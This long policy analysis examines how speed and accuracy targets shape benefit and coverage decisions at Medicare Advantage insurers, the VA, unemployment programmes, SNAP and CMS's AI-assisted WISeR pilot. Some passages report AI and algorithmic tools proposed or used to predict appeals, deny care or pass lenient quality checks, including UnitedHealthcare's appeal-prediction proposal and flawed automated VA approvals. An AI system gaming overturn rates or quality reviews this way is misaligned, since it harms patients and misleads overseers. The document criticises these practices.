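In December 2022 a group of UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify which post-acute care cases patients were likely to appeal. Appeals and reversals were common in this type of care. A director wrote that the aim was "making the correct decision early in the process". Collecting better information at the start would help everyone, but correcting only the refusals that patients were likely to appeal would be a way of gaming the overturn rate. The emails record a proposal, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations doesn't report whether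 the company built the system.

### The inspector general's reports of June 2026

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) gives more recent figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024 for care in skilled nursing facilities. The insurers refused 12 percent of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those they reconsidered.

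Out of 1,000 requests, that means 120 refusals and about 22 appeals, all but one of them successful. The other 98 patients didn't appeal. Nobody can assume that 95 percent of those 98 refusals were also wrong, for the same reasons that overturn rates are misleading in general. But the reversals alone amount to about 17 percent of all refusals, and those patients had to appeal to get the care, often while waiting in a hospital bed.

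UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the skilled nursing refusals that patients appealed. Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall rate largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42 percent of the appeals. But the overall rate was 95 percent, which means the other insurers reversed about 92 percent, so the rate would have been high even without UnitedHealth. When a company reverses nearly every refusal that is appealed, either its first decisions on these cases were very poor, or new documents justified a different decision almost every time, or it grants appeals whatever their merits. In the last case, the overturn rate could not be used to judge whether the first decisions were right.

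naviHealth processed half of all the skilled nursing requests and refused 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Some of that gap could come from the mix of patients, since insurers and their contractors refused 40 percent of requests from nursing home residents and only 11 percent of the rest. But naviHealth also refused nursing home residents nearly 50 percent more often than other reviewers did, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), so the mix probably isn't the whole explanation.

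HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the two more expensive kinds of facility. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives the figures by company:

| Insurer | Long-term acute care hospital requests refused | Inpatient rehabilitation requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 71% | 66% |
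| Humana | 72% | 54% |
| CVS | 80% | 51% |
| The 16 other insurers | 42% | 41% |

The 19 insurers followed the same pattern overall, denying requests for the costlier stays far more often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports overall denial rates of 65 percent for long-term hospitals, 54 percent for rehabilitation and 12 percent for skilled nursing. For all prior authorization requests in 2024, KFF put the denial rate at 7.7 percent.

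For-profit plans also refused more than non-profit ones, and the inspector general's staff concluded that financial incentives "may be partially driving" the higher rates. According to the Medicare Rights Center, the staff also noted that insurers gain when they refuse skilled nursing and approve cheaper care. Cost is a more natural explanation for these patterns than speed, because pressure for speed alone gives no obvious reason to refuse expensive stays more often than cheap ones. But the expensive facilities also have stricter medical criteria, which would raise refusals even at an insurer that wasn't trying to save money. When patients appealed, insurers reversed only 36 percent of the long-term hospital refusals and 43 percent of the rehabilitation refusals.

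The inspector general's staff said they can't tell from their data which refusals were inappropriate. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the reports left out paperwork problems, such as missing documents, and well-known waste in post-acute care. Both objections have some merit, though missing documents would also suggest that insurers refuse requests when they could ask for the documents instead.

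### Does a person decide?

In the July 2026 letter containing the naviHealth comparison, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations told UnitedHealthcare that the disparities in post-acute care "either endure or have grown worse". UnitedHealthcare's own rate for skilled nursing had risen slightly since 2022, from 12.6 to 12.9 percent, but its rates had fallen from 71.4 to 66 percent for rehabilitation and from 83.7 to 71 percent for long-term hospitals. These comparisons are between one month and a full year, so small changes mean little.

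The senators also asked whether UnitedHealthcare still bars software from making final refusals. Blumenthal had asked the same question in an October letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025), noting that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS had consistently denied using AI to make final decisions about care. The insurers say their automated tools can only approve requests, and anything the tools don't approve goes to a human reviewer.

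According to Healthcare Dive, UnitedHealth and Humana have both faced lawsuits accusing them of using algorithmic tools to deny care to Medicare Advantage members. That accusation goes further than the internal documents. For example, the minutes on UnitedHealthcare's authorization model indicate that clinicians who used it refused more requests, not that the model refused requests by itself.

The insurers' statement may well be accurate, but it proves less than it appears to, because Cigna could have said the same of PxDx, where a doctor signed every refusal. Whether a reviewer really decides depends on how long she has, whether she sees the patient's records and what happens to her if she disagrees with the software. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare for staff numbers, appeal results and policies on AI, but did not specifically ask how many minutes its reviewers spend on each refusal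 or how often they reject the software's recommendation.

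## Public benefit agencies that set targets for both speed and accuracy

Three large American benefit programmes have official standards for both speed and accuracy. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) set itself goals for how quickly and accurately it decides disability claims. States that run unemployment insurance must make most first payments within three weeks, and auditors estimate how much they pay out wrongly. States that run food assistance have a deadline for each application and a measured rate of payment errors. Unlike an insurer, a public agency does not profit from refusing claims, although a 2025 law will give many states a financial stake in food assistance.

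### More decisions and more mistakes

The Department of Veterans Affairs decided 481,000 disability and pension claims in fiscal year 2001 and 797,000 in 2002. Accuracy fell from 89 to 81 percent between those years, according to *Veterans' Benefits* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. At those rates, correct decisions rose from about 428,000 to 646,000, while wrong ones nearly tripled, from about 53,000 to 151,000.

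VA had reported a slight improvement in accuracy over the same period, from 78 to 80 percent. GAO found the decline by comparing answers to substantially similar review questions in both years. VA had an accuracy goal at the time but did little to enforce it. According to GAO, VA gave performance awards to two offices that clearly missed the goal and didn't require offices with poor accuracy to prepare improvement plans.

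### 125 days and 98 percent

At the end of March 2013, VA had a backlog of about 588,000 claims, which it defines as claims waiting more than 125 days. It aimed to eliminate the backlog and reach 98 percent accuracy by 2015.

On April 19, 2013, VA gave its regional offices 60 days to finish every claim that had arrived by July 1, 2011. If certain evidence was missing, such as a private doctor's records, staff were to issue a *provisional rating*, a decision based on the evidence they had. The veteran then had a year to send more, but VA counted the claim as finished as soon as staff issued the provisional rating.

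The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Special Initiative To Process Rating Claims* (2014) estimates that 7,823 claims had left the count in this way by the end of June, although the veterans were still waiting for final decisions. The initiative set out to reduce the number of claims older than two years, which VA reported as 1,258 at that point. Including the claims with provisional ratings would have raised it to about 9,100, seven times as many. The effect on the whole backlog was much smaller. Provisional ratings explain only about 11 percent of its drop of about 71,000 claims since March.

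Provisional ratings also restarted the count of days a veteran had waited. One veteran waited 901 days for a decision on his whole claim, but his office recorded one claim that took 806 days and, once the missing evidence arrived, a second that took one day. Those two figures average 403.5 days.

Under the normal procedure, staff could already grant the parts of a claim that the evidence supported and keep the rest open, so provisional ratings didn't get anyone paid sooner. They only made refusals quicker. In 20 of the 35 provisional ratings that the inspectors examined, staff had refused everything without waiting for the missing evidence. Offices then gave provisionally rated claims low priority because they no longer counted toward the backlog. About 6,860 veterans were still waiting in January 2014.

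The inspectors found mistakes in 77 of the 240 decisions they reviewed, or 32 percent. The rate was 83 percent for provisional ratings and 23 percent for final ones. Only 22 decisions had a mistake that had already changed a payment, and the inspectors had no comparison group of ordinary claims, so the 32 percent doesn't measure the harm done by the deadline. But staff and managers at several offices told the inspectors that pressure to finish on time had led to mistakes.

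The accuracy goal still applied during the initiative, and VA had ordered quality reviews to continue. Managers in Lincoln and Waco stopped the reviews for the last two weeks to meet the deadline. In Los Angeles, management steered claims toward provisional ratings, telling staff, "When in doubt, rate provisionally", and adding that quality reviewers weren't counting errors on those ratings.

A later investigation found a gap in the backlog figure unrelated to provisional ratings. In the first half of fiscal year 2016, staff finished about 63,600 claims that had taken more than 125 days but were in categories that VA left out of the backlog. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that the official figure covered only about 79 percent of late claims. Offices generally worked on the counted categories first, so the others waited longer. The average age of the counted claims fell from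 238 days in June 2013 to about 90 days in May 2018. That is a large improvement even allowing for changes in the work, but it overstates how much faster the whole system became.

### Accuracy per claim and accuracy per issue

A single claim often covers several medical conditions, or issues, such as a bad knee and hearing loss. Until October 2012, VA reported only the share of claims with no mistake that affected the veteran's benefits. It then also began reporting the share of individual issues that staff decided correctly. If a claim has five issues and staff get one wrong, it scores zero on the first measure and 80 percent on the second.

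The 98 percent goal is much easier to reach on the second measure. If staff decide each issue correctly 98 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will get 94 percent of three-issue claims entirely right, but only 90 percent of five-issue claims. To get 98 percent of five-issue claims entirely right, they would need to decide 99.6 percent of issues correctly.

Even so, VA had a good reason to add the new measure. The average claim had 2.8 issues in 2009 and 4.9 in 2013, so accuracy per claim could fall even if staff were as careful as before. Accuracy per issue is also stricter in one respect, because it counts some mistakes that don't affect the current payment. GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014) criticizes VA for publishing both figures without explaining why one tends to be higher. Accuracy per claim was 89.5 percent in fiscal year 2013, well short of the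 goal.

Both speed and accuracy may have improved around that time. In fiscal year 2012, accuracy per claim was 86.5 percent for claims that stayed in one office and 82.6 percent for those that VA moved between offices to spread the work. The 2013 figure of 89.5 percent suggests a gain of about three points, in a year when the backlog began to fall. Unlike in 2002, every office had a dedicated quality team, which VA introduced in March 2012. These teams checked some claims for common errors that staff could correct before the decisions became final.

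The evidence that the teams caused the improvement is weak, because VA hadn't evaluated whether their special reviews raised accuracy. The official accuracy rate may also have been too high. VA replaced about 10 percent of the claims first selected for audit, which had moved between offices, even though such claims had tended to be less accurate.

The choice of measure came up again at a congressional hearing in April 2026. According to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), VA officials testified that the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, and that accuracy was above 94 percent, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that the 94 percent figure measured accuracy per issue and that accuracy per claim was 83.31 percent, which means that about one claim in six contained a mistake.

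Sandra Flint, a senior VA official, replied that accuracy per issue shows managers where the problems are, while accuracy per claim hides this because one mistake makes the whole claim wrong. That is a sensible reason for managers to use accuracy per issue, but veterans want to know the chance that their whole claim is right. The 83 percent is also lower than the 2013 figure, though this doesn't prove that staff have become less careful, because a 2022 law on toxic exposure made many claims more complicated and the number of issues per claim may have changed. By VA's preferred measure, speed and accuracy have both improved since 2025. To confirm this, VA would also need to show accuracy per claim over the same period, for claims with the same number of issues.

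### A quality target that one employee met

Before VA pays a disability claim, a senior employee usually confirms the dates, signatures and service records and authorizes the decision. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes one such employee in Philadelphia, who authorized about 85,300 claims in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, 19 times the national average. The employee averaged 4.7 minutes per claim, compared with about 21 for colleagues in similar jobs.

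Inspectors took a random sample of 32 decisions that the employee had authorized in the first half of 2024 and found at least one error in 27 of them. They estimated that about 84 percent of the 15,600 decisions from those six months had an error, although some of the errors were procedural and didn't affect anyone's benefits.

The employee had an individual quality target and met it in all three years. Reviewers generally checked three cases a month, well under 1 percent of the employee's work. If 84 percent of files have an error, the chance that three random files are all clean is 0.16³, or about 0.4 percent, so the small sample can't fully explain how the employee met the target. The reviewers must also have missed errors that the inspectors caught, or scored them more leniently. They used a checklist of separate tasks, so a file with one mistake may have kept most of its marks.

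In October 2023 the district director told the head of the Philadelphia office that it was "not physically possible" for the employee to authorize so many claims and do the job properly. The office defended the employee, saying the claims were simple and a supervisor had already screened them. It also had a reason not to look too closely, because the employee supplied more than 35 percent of its annual goal for completed claims, and that goal was part of the office head's performance standards.

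The VA office eventually responded to the quality problem by limiting the employee to eight to ten claims an hour, or six to eight minutes each. Nobody checked whether the employee was opening the documents.

### What VA has automated

VA's main automated tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's records and shows staff which requirements the evidence appears to meet. For example, it can check whether a sailor served close enough to certain coasts to qualify for benefits. VA says the tool can't refuse a claim and that staff make every disability decision. According to The War Horse, the tool now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes.

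This could speed up decisions without rushing anyone, because much of the wait comes before the decision. At the time of a July 2026 hearing, 80 percent of pending claims were still in evidence gathering, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

The benefit depends on the software finding the right evidence. In 2023 inspectors examined 60 high blood pressure claims that the automated system had processed, and Fox News reported that 27 percent had ended in wrong decisions. According to The War Horse, the software had missed relevant information and failed to recognise duplicates. Sixty claims about one condition don't show how well the software works today, and VA says it updates it every six to eight weeks. But employees may be less likely to look for pages the software missed when it has already selected pages for them.

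VA goes further with benefits for the survivors of veterans who died from a service-related condition. Software can approve these claims, authorize payment and write to the survivor with no human involvement. Anything it can't approve goes to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 automatic approvals between September 2023 and August 2024:

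| Problem | Automatic approvals affected |
|---|---|
| Any legal or procedural deficiency | At least 8,000 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | At least 7,000 |
| Improper payment | At least 190, worth $2.7 million or more |

Most of the survivors did qualify, so the first row understates how accurately the software chose whom to pay. The missing findings still matter, because later decisions about the same claim must follow them unless there is strong evidence against them.

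VA's own quality reviews didn't reveal the extent of these problems because they used a separate checklist for automated decisions. Reviewers checked whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to approve the claim. They didn't check whether the letter contained everything the law requires, which they do check for staff decisions. An automated decision could therefore get a better quality score than a staff decision with the same mistakes. Any comparison of the two needs a common checklist, and VA accepted the inspectors' recommendation to revise the checklist for automated decisions.

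VA also changed one of the rules. Its manual had required a long explanation of each decision, which the software almost never provided. After the inspectors reported this in March 2025, VA dropped the requirement for both staff and software. The change may have been sensible, since the inspectors agreed that a short explanation is often enough. But it also lowers the defect rate without improving any letters, much as VA's old accuracy figures had changed depending on which questions reviewers asked.

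### Unemployment insurance

Federal standards require states to pay 87 percent of first unemployment claims within 14 to 21 days, and to decide correctly in that time whether the worker qualifies. The Century Foundation, a research institute, notes that these two requirements conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* also lists the payment deadlines among the long-standing obstacles to preventing improper payments. For example, a state may have to decide a claim before it has resolved a dispute about why someone lost a job.

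During the pandemic, payments became both slower and less accurate. This trade-off does not explain that, because it implies that one measure improves as the other worsens. Under one emergency programme, states took 50 days on average to pay a claimant, according to an audit by the Labor Department's inspector general reported in Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). The estimated share of money that states paid improperly rose from 9.2 percent in fiscal year 2020 to 18.9 percent in 2021.

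GAO reports that improper payments rose from $8.0 billion to $78.1 billion. Much of that increase came from growth in the programme. Based on the two percentages, total payments grew from about $87 billion to $413 billion, so improper payments would have reached about $38 billion even at the old rate.

Tracking both speed and accuracy helps managers avoid the wrong remedy when delays and improper payments get worse together. The more likely cause is then something that harms both, such as too few trained staff or failing computers. Someone who saw only the improper payments might have told states to slow down, or to drop checks if they had seen only the delays.

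The inspector general found that states with modern computer systems launched the new programmes significantly faster and made first payments sooner. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2024) describes criminals exploiting weaknesses in old systems and cites a GAO estimate that thieves took at least $100 billion. Better systems could therefore improve both speed and accuracy, but the evidence on speed is only a correlation, and states that had replaced their computers may also have been better run.

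The measures can reveal a lack of capacity but can't fix it. Backlogs and poor service were still a critical weakness of state programmes after the emergency, according to *Building Resilience* (2025), a plan for reforming the system.

### States that reviewed their own errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households buy food. The federal government has paid for the benefits, while states decide which households qualify and how much each one gets. Federal law gives states 30 days to decide most applications and seven days to decide those from households in urgent need.

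The main quality measure is the *payment error rate*, the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. State employees review a sample of cases every month, and federal staff re-examine some of them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control* (2026). The federal government publishes the results along with the share of applications each state decides on time.

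States could earn bonuses for low error rates and face penalties for high ones, so they had a financial interest in what their own reviewers found. From about 2009, several hired the same consultant, Julie Osnes, to help lower their rates. Virginia later admitted that its reviewers had learned to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. According to the Department of Justice, reviewers who couldn't do so were to look for a reason to drop the case from the sample.

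Suppose a state reviews 1,000 cases in which every household should have received the same benefit, but 80 households got twice that amount. Measured, for simplicity, against the benefits households should have received, the error rate is 8 percent. If reviewers declare 20 of those 80 cases correct and drop another 30 from the review, they report 30 errors in 970 cases, or 3.1 percent, even though no household's benefit has become more accurate.

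In Wisconsin, the consultant's pay depended on the state winning a bonus, according to Agri-Pulse. The state's error rate was 7.38 percent in 2008. It received bonuses for the next three years, but the Department of Justice said it wasn't entitled to them. Wisconsin and Virginia each agreed to repay about $7 million. The Northside Sun reports that Mississippi must repay $5 million and that six other states have repaid $41 million. Osnes and her firm paid $751,571 to settle allegations that they had caused states to submit false data.

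In these cases the distortion shifted to the quality measure itself, and the speed measure did not reveal this. A state could decide applications on time, report few errors and appear to do well on both measures. Federal re-examination was meant to be an independent check, but Virginia's biased reviews continued for about five years. Re-examining some of the files gives limited protection if state reviewers can also influence which cases stay in the sample.

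### Making states pay for errors

A law enacted in July 2025 raises the stakes considerably. From fiscal year 2028, a state's payment error rate will determine how much of the cost of benefits it has to pay:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A small increase in the error rate near these thresholds can cost a state far more than the additional errors themselves. Florida distributes about $6.8 billion in benefits a year. If its error rate rose from 5.9 to 6 percent, the additional errors would total about $7 million, but the state would owe $340 million. Nebraska's 2025 rate was only a tenth of a point below the 6 percent threshold, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. This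 is a quality floor with a severe penalty, and audit samples have enough random error to put a state on the wrong side of it.

The law also delays payments for the states with the highest error rates. States with rates of at least 13.34 percent in 2025 don't have to pay until fiscal year 2029. According to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026), this helps six states and the District of Columbia, including Alaska, where the rate was above 23 percent. States that reach the same level in 2026 could get a delay until 2030. A state with a rate of 13 percent could therefore save money if its error rate rose slightly.

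The law's payment rule imposes a very large charge for one kind of error but none for late decisions, whereas Countrywide rewarded speed and suspended its penalty for poor quality. The error rate also covers only households that receive benefits, so it omits eligible families that a state wrongly refuses or that give up on the paperwork.

Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, works out that a state gains by enrolling a household only if the expected error, as a share of that household's benefit, is below the state's current error rate. Suppose a state with an 8 percent rate has 100 households that each receive $300 a month. The average error is $15 for the 80 households with steady incomes and $60 for the 20 whose working hours keep changing. Total errors are $2,400 out of $30,000 in benefits, or 8 percent. If new paperwork drives away those 20 households, errors fall to $1,200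 out of $24,000, or 5 percent. The state's share of the cost drops from 10 percent to nothing, even though it calculates nobody's benefit more accurately.

### Early signs of more paperwork

Some states have already tightened their checks. According to Washington County News, Florida now requires documents for rent and utility costs, which households could previously report themselves, and a state official described the change as part of the effort to get below 6 percent. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports in *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* that other states are adding paperwork that makes it much harder for eligible families to get and keep benefits. The Center opposes the law, but Florida's change shows that the concern is reasonable.

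Asking for a rent receipt can help an agency correct a real error, so requiring more paperwork isn't always a way of gaming targets. The effect of the extra paperwork depends on how many benefit amounts it corrects and how many eligible families it drives away.

The number of people receiving SNAP fell by 10 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, even as unemployment rose slightly. Corinth notes that commentators have recently blamed the 2025 reforms, especially the payment rule. The timing fits, but the law also changed other parts of the programme, so the decline alone doesn't show how many families left because of efforts to reduce errors.

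The 2025 error rates can't answer the question either. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, points out that these rates mostly reflect how states worked before the law. States usually approve households for six or 12 months at a time, so error rates measured soon after a reform still include many decisions made before it.

FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, argues that speed and accuracy in SNAP tend to improve or worsen together, because a state with a backlog pays benefits based on outdated information. Excessive checking lengthens the backlog by adding steps to every case, and FRAC recommends more staff and simpler rules. The mechanism is plausible, and it resembles what happened to unemployment insurance in the pandemic. But the 2025 law also cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent, according to Brookings, and that makes it harder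 to hire those staff.

If the new checks delay decisions, the application timeliness rate should show it, but that rate doesn't count eligible families who lose SNAP benefits at renewal because they can't produce a document. To find out how many do, states would have to contact a random sample of households whose benefits stopped over missing paperwork and check whether they still qualified.

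## Medicare rules that measure both decision time and decision quality

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, measures both the speed and the quality of many coverage decisions, but the consequences of the results vary a lot. One CMS rule requires insurers to meet deadlines and publish how often they deny requests. A CMS pilot programme in six states adjusts its payments to private reviewers based on a score for timeliness and accuracy. CMS also rates Medicare Advantage plans on how promptly they decide appeals and how often an outside reviewer agrees with their decisions.

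### Deadlines and public figures

CMS issued its prior authorization rule in January 2024. Insurers must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and ordinary ones within seven calendar days, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2024). From 2026 they must also give a specific reason for every denial. *Payers’ prior authorization denial rates go public* (Becker's Payer Issues) explains that insurers must publish how often they deny requests, how quickly they decide and how often appeals overturn their denials. The first reports were due on March 31, 2026.

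The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the children's health programme and plans sold on HealthCare.gov, although the HealthCare.gov plans don't have to meet the deadlines. It leaves out drugs, employers' plans and plans sold on state-run marketplaces, as the law firm Manatt points out in *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. A proposal in the Federal Register, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Interoperability Standards* (April 2026), has sections on electronic prior authorization for drugs and on decision times.

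The rules set a legal limit on decision time but only require quality measures to be published. Publishing decision times is still useful, because with only a seven-day deadline to meet, a department that used to take three days might start taking seven. Publishing denial rates is also useful, because the easiest way to meet a deadline on an incomplete request is to deny it.

Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 valid requests and 100 of them lack a medical record. If it waits for the records and approves those 100 on day ten, it decides 90 percent of requests on time. Suppose it instead refuses them on day seven, approves them once the doctors resubmit, and counts each resubmission as a new request. It can then report 1,100 decisions, all on time, with a denial rate of 9.1 percent, though the 100 patients wait at least as long. The denial rate gives some sign of the problem, but the overturn rate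 doesn't, because a resubmission isn't an appeal. Only the time from first request to final approval would show how long the patients waited.

The published figures are also aggregates, which can conceal a large change in one type of care. UnitedHealthcare's overall refusal rate, for example, concealed a steep rise in refusals of post-acute care that separate figures for each type of care would have shown.

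### How WISeR pays its reviewers

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model introduced it for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one private company reviews the requests with the help of AI. CMS's Federal Register notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), cites Medicare Advantage plans that reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear criteria.

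Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company should normally answer a doctor's request within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A clinician must review each refusal before the company issues it. The doctor can then resubmit any number of times and ask to discuss the case with a clinician. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

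The company earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, it earns

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient gets the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the company isn't paid for savings that Medicare was making anyway. The quality multiplier depends on the company's score for the quarter.

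For a service with a benchmark of $1,000, a 10 percent discount leaves $900, and a quarter of that is $225.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for a refusal | Payment for an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $225.00 | $0 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $213.75 | $0 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $202.50 | $0 |

For any single request, the quality adjustment can't outweigh the reward for refusing. Even with the worst possible score, a refusal that stands earns $202.50 more than an approval. A company with the top score earns $225,000 from 1,000 such refusals, and a company with the worst score can earn slightly more from 1,112.

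The amounts also grow with the price of the service. At the same discount, refusing a $10,000 implant earns $2,250, though reviewing it is unlikely to take ten times as much work as reviewing a $1,000 service.

### When a wrong refusal pays

A company loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and gets approval, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. CMS takes back any such payment it has already made. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this encourages accurate first decisions, because the company earns at most one payment per patient for a service and bears the cost of every resubmission.

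To test that argument, suppose a company handles 10,000 requests, correctly refuses 1,000 and has a top quality score. It considers wrongly refusing another 300. A clinician's review costs $50, each corrected refusal needs a second review, and software approvals cost nothing. The table gives the company's gain or loss from the 300 wrong refusals.

| Wrong refusals later corrected | Score stays in top band | Score falls to bottom band |
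|---|---|---|
| None | +$52,500 | +$23,250 |
| 150 | +$11,250 | −$14,625 |
| All 300 | −$30,000 | −$52,500 |

Whether the company profits depends mostly on how many refusals are corrected. If nobody challenges them, it profits even with the worst quality score, and if every doctor resubmits successfully, it loses money even with the best. When about half are corrected, the quality score determines whether the company profits, because a low score reduces its payment for every refusal, including the 1,000 correct ones.

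But 300 wrong refusals might not lower a company's score much. If the score were the share of all decisions that were right, a company with 300 mistakes in 10,000 decisions would get 97 percent and keep its full payment. CMS could avoid this by scoring refusals separately, since 300 mistakes in 1,300 refusals would be an error rate of 23 percent.

Any score that adds timeliness and accuracy together also lets a company make up for poor accuracy with speed. The actual weights may differ, but if each counted for half, a company that decided everything on time and got 70 percent of decisions right would score 85 percent, just enough for full payment.

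CMS has stronger penalties than the multiplier. It says it will audit companies regularly, and it can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme. Losing the contract would cost a company far more than 10 percent of its payments, so the threat of removal could discourage wrong refusals if CMS detects them and companies expect it to act.

CMS's actuary warned that companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

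### Delays in the first months

Much of what the public knows about WISeR's first months comes from internal records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The records show that companies missed the 72-hour limit on a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

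CMS later required Virtix Health, the company covering Washington, to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Healthcare Dive reported that Virtix said it hadn't received a corrective action plan.

A rushed launch explains these delays better than the payment formula, which is probably not the main cause because a company earns nothing from a request it leaves unanswered. CMS announced the programme in June 2025 and started it about six months later. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned that its software wasn't fully tested and said it would automatically approve every request until it was. Automatic approval would have been fast and avoided wrongful refusals, but it would not have reduced waste. In March, Ohio doctors were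 still complaining of long waits.

Some of those waits might not appear in the timeliness figures, because a company could decide a request on time while the patient still waits for the doctor to get a tracking number. The doctor needs this number to bill Medicare, and a separate Medicare contractor can take 24 to 36 hours to create it. The three-day limit for a decision applies whether or not the number exists. One Ohio respondent reported waiting more than a month and a half for tracking numbers while patients' operations were cancelled.

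Repeated refusals have a similar effect. If a company takes three days for each decision and refuses a request twice before approving it, it meets the limit every time, but the patient waits nine days plus the time the doctor needs to prepare two new submissions.

### Refusals and missing treatment

Together, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that doctors got approval on the first try for only 62 percent of requests, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. In its complaint, EFF contrasts the Texas figure with about 92 percent in Medicare Advantage, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny* by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

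That comparison is biased against WISeR. Medicare Advantage's figure covers many kinds of care, while WISeR covers services that CMS chose because it suspected waste. Doctors in traditional Medicare were also new to the paperwork, so more of their first requests may have been incomplete. A low approval rate can result from careful review, careless review or missing documents.

Figures on reversals would help distinguish between these explanations. Healthcare Dive reports that members of Congress have asked CMS how many refusals the companies overturned after a discussion with the doctor, and when CMS will release its audits. The audits would be more informative than the reversal figures if they include refusals that no doctor challenged.

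The best evidence on the programme's effects is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, described in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. Between January and June 2026, spinal injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other WISeR services by 19.5 percent, relative to the change elsewhere. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in services that CMS had planned to include but left out, so the approval requirement probably caused the decline.

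| Drop relative to other states | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal injections | About 21% | About 9% |
| Other WISeR services | 21% | 18% |

The smaller drop in injections in the second quarter suggests that some patients got their treatment late rather than not at all. An injection delayed from March to April makes the first-quarter drop look larger and the second-quarter drop look smaller. Doctors may also have learned what the companies wanted to see.

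As Neprash acknowledged, the study can't show whether the missing treatment was wasteful. But it does capture care that doctors stopped requesting, which refusal rates leave out. If a doctor gives up on injections because the paperwork takes too long, the company has no request to refuse, and the patient appears in neither the timeliness figures nor the accuracy audits.

### CMS's reply to its critics

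CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* quotes Abe Sutton, the official in charge of the pilot, as saying it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". Medicare spending does include waste. The same report cites a warning from the health department's inspector general that Medicare spending on skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds, had risen by nearly 700 percent in two years. But KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes much of that growth to rising prices, which prior authorization does not directly affect.

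CMS also points out that a clinician reviews every refusal. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, critics reply that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to software, and EFF argues that reviewers need enough time to evaluate a request and the authority to override the recommendation. The participant guide requires the review but sets no minimum time for it. Cigna's 1.2-second refusals give CMS good reason to collect data on how long reviewers spend on each request and to publish how often they reject the software's recommendation.

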